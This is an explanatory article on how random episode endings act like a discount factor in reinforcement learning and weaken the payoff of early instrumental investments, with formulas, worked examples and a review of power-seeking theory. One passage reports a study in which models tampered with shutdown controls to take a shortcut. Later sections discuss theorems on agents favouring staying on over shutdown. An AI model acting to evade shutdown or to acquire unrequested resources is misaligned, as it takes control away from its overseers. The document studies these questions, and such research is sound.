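# Random episode termination as implicit discounting of instrumental investment

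## What are random episode endings and instrumental investments?

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns, through trial and error, to make a series of decisions that earn as much reward as possible. The program usually trains in separate runs, called episodes, and in some settings an episode can end at any moment for reasons unrelated to the program's decisions. This makes later rewards less likely to arrive, which lowers the value of any step that sacrifices something now for a later benefit. If the chance of ending stays constant throughout, it has the same effect on expected reward as discounting, which means giving rewards less weight the further off they are. This matters to AI safety researchers because some of the behaviour that worries them, such as an AI system acquiring money or computing power that nobody asked it to acquire, often requires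 a sacrifice first and brings its benefit later.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Consider, as an example, a robot on a parcel-sorting line. Time runs in steps, numbered from 0. At each step the robot, called the agent, observes the state of its surroundings, called the environment. The state consists of which parcel is in front of the robot, how full the bins are, and how much charge its battery holds. The robot then picks an action, such as dropping the parcel in a bin, waiting, or driving off to recharge. The environment moves to a new state, and the robot receives a reward, which is always a single number. Here the reward is 1 for a parcel in the correct bin and 0 for anything else.

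A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, or gives each action a probability. "Sort whatever is in front, and recharge once the battery drops below a fifth" is a policy. An episode is one run of the robot from a starting state until it stops, and the return is the sum of the rewards it collects in that run, so a robot that sorts 60 parcels correctly has a return of 60. The same policy will give different returns from one episode to the next, since chance affects both the parcels and the stopping time, so policies are compared by their average return. The value function gives, for each state, the return that the agent can expect from there on if it follows a given policy. A full battery has a higher value than an empty one, even though it earns no reward by itself.

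Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, describes the agent's aim as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, a special case of the older principle of maximising expected utility. In practice most algorithms maximise a weighted sum instead. They multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step the reward lies in the future:

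r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. In Murphy's account, the discount factor keeps the sum finite when a run has no end and favours policies that reach their goals quickly. At γ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward.

Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. With γ = 0.95, the expected length is then about 20 steps, or two seconds if each step takes a tenth of a second. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) lists other interpretations, including impatience and the falling value of money, where (1 − γ)/γ acts as an interest rate. A discount factor in code may represent any of these, or it may not correspond to anything in the task.

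### Three ways for an episode to end

The robot may stop because it has put the day's last parcel in its bin, which is an ending that is part of the task itself. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, part of the documentation for a software library of practice environments, gives success, failure and a robot falling over as examples. The agent strongly influences when such an ending comes, since a faster robot finishes sooner and a clumsy one falls earlier. The length can still vary a lot from run to run. Murphy's example is a conversation with a chatbot, whose length depends on both the chatbot's choices and how the user happens to reply.

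Or a bell rings after a set number of steps, whatever the robot is doing. Designers impose such limits partly for convenience. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* mentions keeping an agent from wandering in circles forever and giving it more varied experience. In the simulated control tasks that Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, used to compare agents, the limit was 1,000 steps in every task but one, where it was 50. (Some learning algorithms treat a limit as a true end and others as a mere interruption, which affects whether they count the rewards that would have followed.)

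A time limit changes what an agent should do if the agent can predict when it will come. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a game of two states. In the first, the agent can stay put for a reward of 0 or jump to the second for a reward of 1. It can't leave the second state, and every further step there gives a reward of -1. An agent that knows the length of the game should therefore stay put until the last step and then jump. They saw similar behavior in a simulated one-legged robot whose reward grew with distance. When the robot received the remaining time as an input, it learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, in what they call a "photo finish", because the episode would end before the fall could reduce its reward.

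In the two-state game, an agent that cannot see the clock can do no better than stay put forever. To such an agent the time limit looks like a chance event, but its apparent probability depends on the agent's behavior, so hiding a fixed limit does not turn it into a constant chance of ending. Pardo and colleagues point out that an agent that stays in its starting state for a whole episode of T steps will see the episode end from that state on one step in T, while an agent that always leaves at once will never see an episode end there.

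A power cut, by contrast, can come at any step, and neither the robot's actions nor the state of the sorting line makes it more or less likely. Dewanto and Gallagher give the examples of a person shutting down a robot, an engine failing in bad weather, and the death of a living organism. Endings like these, whose probability does not depend on the agent's actions or state, are called external termination. In the simplest case, the episode stops after each step with the same probability p, which statisticians would call the hazard rate. Under a constant p, a robot that has already run for 500 steps has as much time left, on average, as one that has just started, and it has no fixed last step to prepare for.

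Real interruptions are seldom this simple. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a single constant may describe the endings badly when they depend on states or actions, as they would for a robot that sometimes drives near a staircase. The constant case is still the natural place to start because its arithmetic is simple and it shows most clearly how an uncertain future affects a present decision.

### Instrumental investment

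When the parcel robot leaves to recharge, it sorts fewer parcels now so that it can sort more later. This is an instrumental investment, an early action that gives up some reward and that an agent takes only for the rewards it makes possible later. Other examples are building a tool, exploring a warehouse to learn where the bins are, and stockpiling a resource. The benefit may last a long time, but it usually starts after a delay. The build time, d, is the number of steps from the start of the investment to its first benefit.

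Investments of this kind matter to AI safety because some of them would serve almost any goal. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would show certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracted them, even if the systems' goals looked harmless. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is chess. It has a reason to acquire computing power, which would help it run its algorithms, and money, which would buy chess books and tutors. Staying in operation serves even more goals, since a system that no longer exists cannot work towards any. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) notes that many of the scenarios in which AI does large-scale harm become worse if the system resists shutdown or takes resources that people need.

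The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in 2012, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the thesis conflates the claim that something would be useful for many goals with the claim that agents will in fact pursue it. Money would be useful to Thorstad for many purposes, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Turner and colleagues gave the thesis some mathematical support in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), proving that under certain conditions, actions that keep options open tend to be optimal. Thorstad replies that neither this theorem nor the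 informal arguments establish the much stronger conclusion that AI systems would seek power to a catastrophic degree.

Current models sometimes behave this way, though not often in realistic settings. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten models office-like computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as tampering with the controls that were about to shut down a machine. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two of the ten models accounted for about two thirds of those cases. Blocking the official route, so that only the shortcut could complete the task, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. So the usefulness of a shortcut affects whether models take it, at least when nothing else works. But these tasks were short, so we learn little from them about how models weigh distant benefits.

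More reinforcement learning does not always increase this behaviour either. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested a language model with 7 billion parameters on the same 76 prompts at each stage of its training. The share of answers that expressed such reasoning was 25.0% after the model had learned to imitate example answers, and 38.2% after a second stage that trained it to favour better answers over worse ones. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the share reached 46.1% around step 200 and fell to 11.8% by the end. The two AI models that judged the answers agreed only 55% of the time near the peak, so the exact height of the peak is doubtful. The test also scored only what the model wrote, not whether it would give anything up to evade shutdown.

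This debate largely leaves out what an agent must give up to make an investment and how long the investment takes to help. Bostrom's thesis concerns what would help an agent reach its goal, but it doesn't address whether the help is worth the sacrifice or will arrive in time. A random ending bears on both questions, and a simple example is enough to study them.

### The tool example

Suppose that the parcel robot can build a tool, but only at step 0. Building it immediately reduces the robot's reward by 20 units. The tool is ready at step 10, and from then on it adds 1 unit of reward at every step until the episode ends. The robot's other rewards are the same with or without the tool, so we can ignore them when comparing the two options. The tool does not affect when the episode ends, and the robot weights all rewards equally, with no discount factor of its own.

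The notation is as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the tool example |
|---|---|---|
| t | the number of a step, counted from 0 | the robot pays at t = 0 |
| L | the length of the episode in steps, at least 1 | random |
| p | the chance that the episode stops after a given step, if it has lasted until then | constant |
| P(L > t) | the survival probability: the chance that the episode is still running at step t | (1−p)^t |
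| d | the build time | 10 |

An episode of length L consists of steps 0 to L − 1. Step 0 always takes place, and the episode can first end right after it. Dewanto and Gallagher use this convention for the episode's length, but authors differ on whether the reward for the action at step t is numbered t or t + 1, so formulas from different sources can differ by one step. If the chance of ending after each step is a constant p, the average length is 1/p, also called the effective horizon. With p = 0.02, episodes last 50 steps on average, and the chance that one is still running is 82% at step 10 and 13% at step 100.

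If the robot knew the episode's length beforehand, it could calculate whether to build the tool. An episode of 10 steps or fewer ends before the tool has produced anything, so building it leaves the robot 20 units worse off. An episode of 30 steps includes 20 steps with a working tool, from step 10 to step 29, which is just enough to recover the 20 units. In an episode of 100 steps, building the tool leaves the robot 70 units better off.

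When the ending is random, the robot has to decide whether to build the tool at step 0, before it can tell which of these episodes it is in. If it builds the tool, it gives up the 20 units for certain, since P(L > 0) = 1, but it gets each later unit only if the episode lasts that long. The tool is therefore worth building only if the chance of ending is below some threshold.

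## Why does a constant chance of ending act like a discount factor?

That threshold depends on the expected value, at step 0, of a unit of reward at step t. The robot receives the reward only if the episode lasts that long, which has probability (1−p)^t, so the expected value is also (1−p)^t. An agent with a discount factor of 1 − p would give the reward the same weight in an episode that never ends. The proof is short, but it relies on assumptions that can fail.

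### The proof

Let r_t be the reward the robot earns at step t, or would have earned if the episode had lasted that long. The return is the sum of the rewards from step 0 to step L − 1. We can also write it as an infinite sum by multiplying each r_t by a switch that equals 1 if the episode is still running at step t (L > t) and 0 if it has ended.

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so we can treat each step separately. Nothing the robot does affects when the episode ends, so the switch at step t is independent of r_t, and the average of their product equals the product of their averages. The average of the switch is just the probability that it equals 1, which is P(L > t). An episode that is running at step t has survived t chances to stop, each with probability 1 − p, so P(L > t) = (1−p)^t. Writing E for an average over everything random, we get:

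E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(L−1)] = E[r₀] + (1−p)E[r₁] + (1−p)²E[r₂] + …

The right-hand side is the expected discounted return of an endless episode with γ = 1 − p. (If the rewards have some upper and lower limit, both sides are finite.)

*Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte, 2025) reaches the same result by sorting episodes by length. An episode's last step is m with probability (1−γ)γ^m. The reward at step n counts in every episode whose last step is n or later, and the probabilities of those episodes add up to γ^n.

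### Two other ways to write it

Most reinforcement learning algorithms work with a recursive equation, which expresses the value of a state through the value of the next one. If V(s) is the value of state s under some policy, r the next reward and s′ the next state, a random ending gives:

V(s) = E[r + (1−p)V(s′)]

The episode stops with probability p at each step, so the agent's expected return includes the value of the next state multiplied by 1 − p. The usual equation for a discounting agent multiplies that value by γ instead, so an algorithm that solves one equation also solves the other.

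The same function V can stand on both sides because the time an episode has left does not depend on how long it has already run. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, note that, in continuous time, only a constant hazard has this property. A constant hazard also keeps an agent's preferences stable. If the robot prefers a large reward at step 60 to a small one at step 50, it will still prefer the large one when it reaches step 49, provided it has learned nothing new about the rewards.

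We can also turn a discounted task into one with random endings by adding one extra state. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) describes this construction. We multiply the probability of every existing move by γ and give the remaining 1 − γ to a move into the new state, which the agent can never leave and where it earns nothing. The expected undiscounted sum of rewards in the new task then equals the expected discounted sum in the original.

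If a reward depends on where the agent arrives, such as a robot's reward for reaching its charger, the agent misses it when the episode ends first. Su and colleagues therefore divide such rewards by γ. A reward for the action itself needs no correction, as in the tool example, where the robot always loses the 20 units at step 0.

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) states the equivalence for action values, meaning the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and then following a given policy. For every policy, state and action, this value is the same whether the task has a discount factor or a constant chance of ending. (The paper expresses the hazard as a continuous rate λ, with γ = e^(−λ), so p = 0.05 corresponds to λ ≈ 0.051.) This is a stronger result than both versions having the same best policy, because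 the difference in value between any two policies and the loss from a single wrong action are also the same in both versions. The paper concludes that training with a discount factor can prepare a policy for a risk of ending that it never faced in training.

### When the agent also discounts

The robot in the tool example has no discount factor of its own, but many agents do. An agent with discount factor γ weights a reward at step t by γ^t, and the episode lasts long enough for the reward to arrive with probability (1−p)^t. The reward's expected weight is therefore γ^t(1−p)^t, the same as with a single discount factor of γ(1−p).

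An agent with γ = 0.99 in a task with p = 0.02 has a combined factor of 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702 and an effective horizon of about 34 steps. Its own discount factor alone would give 100 steps, and the random ending alone would give 50. When both effects are small, the per-step reductions nearly add up (here 0.01 + 0.02 ≈ 0.0298). Setting γ to 0.98 to represent a 2% chance of ending therefore counts the same risk twice if the task already ends that way, and the horizon is about 25 steps instead of 50.

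### How far ahead does such an agent look?

The effective horizon is both the average length of an episode and the sum of all the weights, 1 + (1−p) + (1−p)² + … = 1/p. A steady reward of 1 per step is therefore worth 1/p in total.

The weights shrink gradually, so steps beyond the horizon still count. With p = 0.02, the 50 steps within the horizon carry only 64% of the total weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter definition, the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction ε of the weight. For a geometric discount, this is log ε / log γ, rounded up. Covering 95% of the weight at γ = 0.98 takes 149 steps, about three times the simple horizon. An investment whose rewards arrive after the horizon can therefore still be worth making if those rewards are large enough.

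*Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues, 2024) calculates a suitable discount factor for an industrial process. Suppose a controller makes one decision an hour and the process has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. Twenty years contain 175,200 hours, so γ^175,200 = 0.7, which gives γ ≈ 0.999998. The chance of ending is about two in a million per hour, and the effective horizon is about 491,000 hours, or 56 years. The horizon is longer than 20 years because most such processes last longer than that. With γ = 0.99, a common choice in reinforcement learning, the horizon would be 100 hours, so the controller would plan as if the plant were likely to close within days.

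The discount factor also depends on the length of a step. If the same controller made one decision a day, the right value would be about 0.99995. So a γ close to 1 does not show that an agent is patient unless we know how long its steps are.

### Where the idea comes from

Random endings entered the mathematics of sequential decisions through game theory. In *Stochastic Games*, Shapley (1953) studied two players whose moves determine both their payoffs and the next state of the game, where play has some chance of stopping at every step. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call Shapley's model the first general dynamic model of a game. They credit him with proving that the game has a stationary equilibrium, in which each player's strategy depends only on the current state.

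In Shapley's stochastic games, the chance of stopping keeps the expected total payoff finite, as a discount factor does in other models. The lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games* show that if no payoff is larger than M and play stops with probability at least s at every step, the expected total is at most M + (1−s)M + (1−s)²M + …, which equals M/s. The stopping probability in Shapley's model, which is more than 70 years old, can vary with the state and the players' moves, so a constant chance of stopping is a special case.

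Economists reached a similar result by studying uncertain lifespans. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, weighted the benefit of consumption at each age by the probability of being alive at that age. *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, a later paper in the same tradition, uses no other discounting. Human mortality rises with age, though, so these weights do not usually shrink at a constant rate.

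The version used in reinforcement learning concerns a single agent. Ribera Borrell and colleagues trace it to Cyrus Derman's 1970 book on Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of tasks like the robot's. Most readers now learn it from Martin Puterman's textbook, where it is Proposition 5.3.1. Dewanto and Gallagher cite that proposition for the result that expected total reward equals expected discounted reward when the episode's length is geometrically distributed.

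### What the proof assumes

The ending must come from outside the task, independent of the rewards, because the proof multiplies the probability that the episode is still running by the average reward. If a robot gets the most reward near a staircase but also tends to fall down it and end the episode, the runs that last are the ones with lower rewards, and the product is wrong.

The chance of ending must also be constant, and the agent must know it. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) shows that when the chance of an external ending varies from step to step, the weight on step t is still the survival probability. But the weights no longer shrink by the same factor at each step. They also don't shrink by a constant factor when the agent is unsure of p, because an average of different geometric curves is not geometric.

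The third assumption is that nothing of value follows the end. In general, if the agent receives F(s′) when the episode stops on the way to state s′, the recursive equation becomes:

V(s) = E[r + (1−p)V(s′) + pF(s′)]

A fixed reward or penalty at the end of an episode does not change how policies rank, because the episode is certain to end eventually and every policy's value therefore changes by the same amount. But if the parcel robot keeps its tool when the next episode begins, and its objective includes that episode too, then it is better off at the end with the tool than without it. Ending the episode therefore removes less of the tool's value than the discount implies. In the extreme case, where the next episode continues from where the last one stopped, F equals V and the discount disappears.

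Su and colleagues point out that the zero-reward state after an episode ends is a goal if all other rewards are negative and a misfortune if they are all positive. The discount shrinks future penalties just as it shrinks future benefits. If a tool needed burdensome maintenance every 50 steps, an agent that might not last that long would give the maintenance less weight than an agent that was certain to continue.

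Finally, the equivalence requires that the agent care only about its expected return. The proof shows that the two averages are equal, but the distributions of returns can be very different.

### Same average, different spread

Suppose a robot earns 1 unit at every step. In an endless episode with γ = 0.95, its discounted return is always 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. If the episode instead has a probability p = 0.05 of ending after each step, and the robot does not discount, its return is the length of the episode. The mean is still 20, but the variance is (1−p)/p² = 380, so the standard deviation is about 19.5. One episode in 20 ends after a single step, and a few last more than 60 steps.

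This spread makes learning harder even for a risk-neutral agent, because it has to estimate the average from a limited number of episodes. Here it would need 380 episodes to reduce the standard error to 1 unit. Ribera Borrell and colleagues caution that the equivalence holds only in expectation and that its numerical consequences may need further study.

For an agent that does mind risk, the two situations have different values. An agent is risk-averse if it values a random return at or below its mean, which is the sense used in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026). A common way to model such an agent is the entropic risk measure. It assigns a random return G the value −(1/β) ln E[e^(−βG)], where a larger β means a stronger dislike of risk and the limit β → 0 gives back the ordinary mean. The formula gives bad outcomes extra weight,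 so a few very long episodes cannot make up for many short ones. Applied to the robot's two situations, it gives these values:

| | Endless episode, γ = 0.95 | Random ending, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 20 | 20 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 19.5 |
| Chance of a return below 20 | 0% | 62% |
| Value at β = 0.05 | 20 | 14.1 |
| Value at β = 0.1 | 20 | 11.3 |

The difference can change what the agent does. Suppose the robot can choose at step 0 between stopping immediately for a guaranteed 15 units and continuing at 1 unit per step. With the discount factor, continuing is worth 20 units, so the robot continues at any β. With the random ending and β = 0.05, continuing is worth only 14.1 units, so the robot stops.

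Su and colleagues found the same divergence in a one-state task with a reward of −0.2 per step and a 90% chance of continuing. The discounted value did not change with β, while the value under random endings fell as β rose. With negative rewards, the gap can become infinite. If the reward is −1 per step and the chance of continuing is 90%, an agent with β above about 0.105 values the randomly ending task at minus infinity. Very long episodes are rare, but for such an agent, their badness grows with length faster than their probability shrinks.

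Discounting can also make an agent's risk aversion change over time. Su and colleagues show that an agent with an entropic risk measure can follow the same policy at every step under random endings, but its best policy may have to change over time under discounting. Discounting shrinks later rewards, and under this measure an agent is less cautious about small stakes than about large ones. A discounting agent would therefore be less cautious about a gamble at step 100 than about the same gamble at step 0, although a real chance of ending gives it no reason to be.

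The equivalence fails when the agent is risk-averse about its total reward, but it can still hold when the agent is risk-averse about consumption within each period. The consumers in *On Uncertain Lifetimes* get less extra benefit from each further unit they consume in a period, which economists often describe as risk aversion. Their lifetime utility is still a sum over periods, weighted by survival, so we can treat each period's utility as the reward and the proof works as before.

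The parcel robot's tool is a gamble of that second kind. It leaves the robot worse off in short episodes and adds to a total that is already high in long ones, when the robot has had more time to sort parcels. Building the tool therefore widens the spread of returns. As long as the robot's other rewards are never negative, the chance of ending must be lower for the tool to be worth building if the robot is risk-averse about its total return than if it cares only about the average.

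## How much does a constant chance of ending lower the payoff of early acquisition?

For the parcel robot, getting the tool yields a net gain of about 70 units when the chance of ending is 1% per step. At 5%, it yields a net loss of about 8 units. Getting the tool and going without it are equally good at about 3.5%.

### The break-even formula

Suppose an investment costs c at step 0 and adds b units of reward per step from step d onwards. The robot always pays the cost but receives each later benefit only if the episode is still running, so the expected benefit is

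b(1−p)^d + b(1−p)^(d+1) + b(1−p)^(d+2) + … = b(1−p)^d / p

and the net payoff is

b(1−p)^d / p − c.

Here (1−p)^d is the probability that the robot ever gets to use the tool, and 1/p is the average number of steps for which it then uses it. A higher chance of ending reduces both. At p = 0.01, the robot has a 90% chance of using the tool, for 100 steps on average. At p = 0.05, it has a 60% chance of using it, for 20 steps on average. The expected benefit therefore falls from 90 units to 12, by a factor of more than seven, although p has risen only fivefold. (A fixed length of 20 steps, the same average, would leave the robot 10 units worse off instead of 8.)

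If the agent also has its own discount factor γ, 1 − p in the formula becomes γ(1−p), and p becomes 1 − γ(1−p). When p = 0.02, the tool's net payoff is 21 units without this additional discounting and about 5 units with γ = 0.99.

The formula also gives the smallest benefit per step that justifies the investment, cp/(1−p)^d. At p = 0.05, that is 1.67 units, so a tool two thirds better than the robot's would still be worth building. A designer who wants random endings to discourage an investment therefore needs to know roughly how much it is worth to the agent. When c = 0, the net payoff is positive for every p below 1, so random endings do not discourage an agent from picking up a resource that lies in its path.

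### Gradual costs, late payments and growing benefits

In practice, an agent often makes an investment gradually. If building the tool takes the robot away from its parcels for ten steps and it gives up 2 units at each step, the total is still 20, but the robot avoids the remaining losses if the episode ends early. When a total loss c is spread evenly over d steps, the expected loss is (c/d)(1 − (1−p)^d)/p. At p = 0.05 this is 16 units instead of 20, so the net payoff rises from −8 to −4. The break-even chance of ending rises from 3.5% to 4.0%.

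Spreading the work over many steps also affects whether the robot should finish a partly built tool. At p = 0.05, it should not start one from scratch, but it should finish one that needs 7 more steps or fewer, because most of the work and delay are in the past. A robot that was right to start building has no reason to stop halfway unless it learns something new.

The benefit may instead come as a single reward B at step d. The net payoff is then B(1−p)^d − c, and the break-even chance of ending is 1 − (c/B)^(1/d). A single reward of 28.6 units at step 10 has the same break-even point as the robot's tool, but its net payoff varies much less with p because a longer episode adds to a steady benefit but not to a single reward. The net payoff is 6 units at p = 0.01 and −3 units at p = 0.05. The value of a single reward still depends heavily on when it arrives. At p = 0.05, a reward of 100 units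 at step 100 has an expected value of only 0.6 units.

Some resources grow, which can more than offset the risk of ending. Money earns returns, and an agent can use computing power to obtain more computing power. If the benefit grows by a fraction g at each step after it starts, the expected benefit becomes b(1−p)^d / (1 − (1+g)(1−p)). With growth of 3% per step and p = 0.05, the robot's tool gives a net gain of 8 units instead of a net loss of 8. If (1+g)(1−p) is at least 1, the expected benefit has no upper limit. Nothing grows at a constant rate forever, but an agent that expects fast growth for a long time will find early acquisition worthwhile even under a fairly high chance of ending.

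These investments each have a single break-even point, but others can have more than one, so raising the chance of ending does not always make an agent less inclined to invest. Suppose a robot pays 20 units at step 0, receives 60 at step 10, and must repay a debt of 50 at step 50. In an endless episode, it would lose 10 units. At p = 0.05, it gains 12 on average, because the episode will probably end before the debt falls due. The deal is worthwhile only if the chance of ending is between about 0.6% and 10%. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that even when an agent has only two policies to choose from, the better one can switch arbitrarily many times as γ rises.

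### Quick investments survive

The build time is an exponent in the formula, so a long delay substantially lowers the payoff even when the eventual benefit is large. The table compares the robot's tool with a quick, modest investment and a slow, productive one.

| Investment | Cost | Build time | Benefit per step | Net payoff at p = 0.01 | At p = 0.02 | At p = 0.05 | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
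| Quick | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | +44 | +19 | +4 | 8.4% |
| The robot's tool | 20 | 10 | 1 | +70 | +21 | −8 | 3.5% |
| Slow | 20 | 50 | 3 | +162 | +35 | −15 | 3.1% |

At p = 0.01, the slow investment is the best of the three and the quick one is the worst. At p = 0.05, the order reverses, and only the quick one is worth making. Random endings therefore change which investments an agent prefers as well as how many it makes. An agent that gives up a long construction project may still copy a password, which takes one step.

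No single chance of ending rules out all slow investments while allowing all quick ones, because a large enough benefit can make up for any delay. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) studies the same difficulty in the opposite case, where a designer wants the far-sighted policy, the one that remains best for every γ close enough to 1, but the task offers distractions along the way. Even in a simple class of such tasks, choosing a γ that produces this policy can be arbitrarily hard.

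So far the robot could build its tool only at step 0. If it could build at any step, the calculation would be the same each time, since the expected time left never changes under a constant p. Waiting k steps before building multiplies the net payoff expected at step 0 by (1−p)^k. The robot should therefore build immediately if the payoff is positive, because waiting shrinks it, and never build if the payoff is negative.

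With a constant chance of ending, a given delay lowers a reward's value by the same factor at every step of the episode. Under other forms of discounting, that factor can change over time. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) tested a simulated agent whose discount weights fell as a power of time instead of geometrically. The agent took only immediate rewards for about 100 steps, then alternated between immediate and delayed rewards, and eventually pursued only the delayed ones.

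### Tasks that pay only on completion

Many tasks give no reward until the work is done. For example, a language model solving a maths problem may receive 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. In such tasks, the chance of a random ending can make an early investment more attractive.

Suppose a robot is rewarded only for finishing a job that takes n steps. If the episode has probability p of ending at each step, the robot finishes with probability (1−p)^n. With p = 0.05, it has a 21% chance of finishing a 30-step job. If it first spends 8 steps fetching a tool that cuts the job to 15 steps, the total falls to 23 steps and the chance of finishing rises to 31%. Without the random ending, the robot would finish with or without the tool, so an agent that does not discount would have no reason to fetch it.

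A tool may also help by making the job more likely to succeed, even if it doesn't make it shorter. Suppose a different tool also takes 8 steps to fetch and leaves the length of the job unchanged, but raises the chance of doing it correctly from 60% to 90%. The robot should fetch it if 0.9(1−p)^8 is larger than 0.6, which is true when p is below about 0.049. Above that, the added risk that the episode ends before the job is done outweighs the higher chance of doing the job correctly.

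One condition covers both cases. If a tool takes k steps to get, saves j steps of work, and raises the chance of success from q₀ to q₁, it is worth getting when

(q₁/q₀)(1−p)^(k−j) > 1.

A higher chance of ending strengthens the case for acquiring the tool if the tool saves more steps than it takes to acquire, and otherwise weakens it, as in the original example. We therefore can't tell whether random endings discourage acquisition in a task of this kind without knowing how the acquired thing changes the length of the work.

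Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the discounted version of this problem. They show that when γ is close to 1, the value of a policy is approximately

(chance of success) × [1 − (1−γ) × (average number of steps before a success)].

For any finite set of policies, if γ is below 1 but close enough to it, the best policy is the one that succeeds most often, with ties going to the policy whose successful runs are shortest. With a lower γ, the agent may prefer a faster policy that fails more often. For example, if a safe route always succeeds, after 3 or 4 steps with equal probability, and a riskier route takes 2 steps but succeeds only 80% of the time, the safe route is better when γ is above 0.86.

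Ayoub and colleagues then trained language models on maths problems, discounting the reward for a correct answer by the length of the reasoning. The models' answers became substantially shorter but were as accurate as those of models trained without the discount. This fits the theory if the models had been writing reasoning they did not need.

A stronger discount can remove steps that an agent needs. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to complete everyday tasks across several simulated apps, such as changing one alarm and switching off the others. Their method gives each turn credit for the progress and success that follow it. With γ = 0.95, each extra turn, useful or not, reduces the credit of the turns before it by 5% of the value of everything still to come. They call this a "length tax". Removing the discount raised completion rates by about 3, 10 and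 13 percentage points in models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters.

The medium and hard tasks, which needed more turns than the easy ones, suffered the largest losses. In the model with 9 billion parameters, discounting had these effects:

| Task difficulty | Average turns, γ = 1 | Average turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
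| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

The test episodes had no 5% chance of ending, so the models gained nothing from finishing sooner. We can estimate the effect of such a risk by treating every run as having the average length. The two models would each have finished about 26% of medium tasks. On hard tasks, the model trained without discounting would still have done better, finishing 3.9% against 2.8%. So the discount may have removed some steps that were worth taking even under a real 5% risk. The test is imperfect because Ma and colleagues discounted only part of the training signal and the average length includes failed runs.

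### What the power-seeking theorems assume about discounting

The break-even formula applies to one reward and one investment, whereas the theorems on power-seeking concern what most reward functions favour. Whether their conclusions hold can depend on γ. An external chance of ending lowers the effective γ, so it could in principle weaken those conclusions.

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. To say what "most" reward functions favour, they take a reward function and shuffle which states receive which rewards. One action tends to be optimal compared with another if it is optimal in at least as many of the shuffled versions.

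Some of their results hold for every γ. They apply when the future after one action contains a copy of the future after another, with the same options at the same times and possibly more. For example, an agent might be in a corridor with a room at each end, equally far away, where the right room offers everything the left one does and more. Under most reward functions, going right is at least as good as going left. Discounting does not reverse this, because the extra options take no longer to reach. An investment like the robot's tool is different because the agent has to give something up first.

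Turner and colleagues note that these symmetries are hard to satisfy. Their more widely applicable results, including the one on shutdown, assume γ = 1, where an agent maximises its average reward per step over an endless run. Such an agent ignores everything that happens before it reaches its final situation, because losing 20 units of reward or a thousand steps doesn't change its long-run average. Shutdown is a single situation that the agent can't leave, while staying on usually gives it many final situations to choose from, so most reward functions favour staying on.

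An agent's best choice can be very different when γ is slightly below 1 than when γ = 1. Suppose an agent can stay where it is and earn 1 unit per step, or walk for 100 steps without reward to a place where it earns 1.5 units per step. At γ = 1 it should walk. With a chance p of ending at each step, it should walk only if (1−p)^100 is above 2/3, so p must be below about 0.4%. If the walk took 10 steps, the limit would be about 4%.

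The paper does extend one part of its result below γ = 1. Power changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. But such an action is not always optimal for most reward functions. In the paper's example, it is optimal for only a third of them, because for the others it is a detour. The paper leaves the link between power and optimality at γ just below 1 to future work, and conjectures that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

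In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) study a trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. They assume that the agent has learned a reward function consistent with its behaviour in training, and that all such functions are equally likely. None of the states it can now reach appeared in training, so its training doesn't constrain the rewards it assigns to them.

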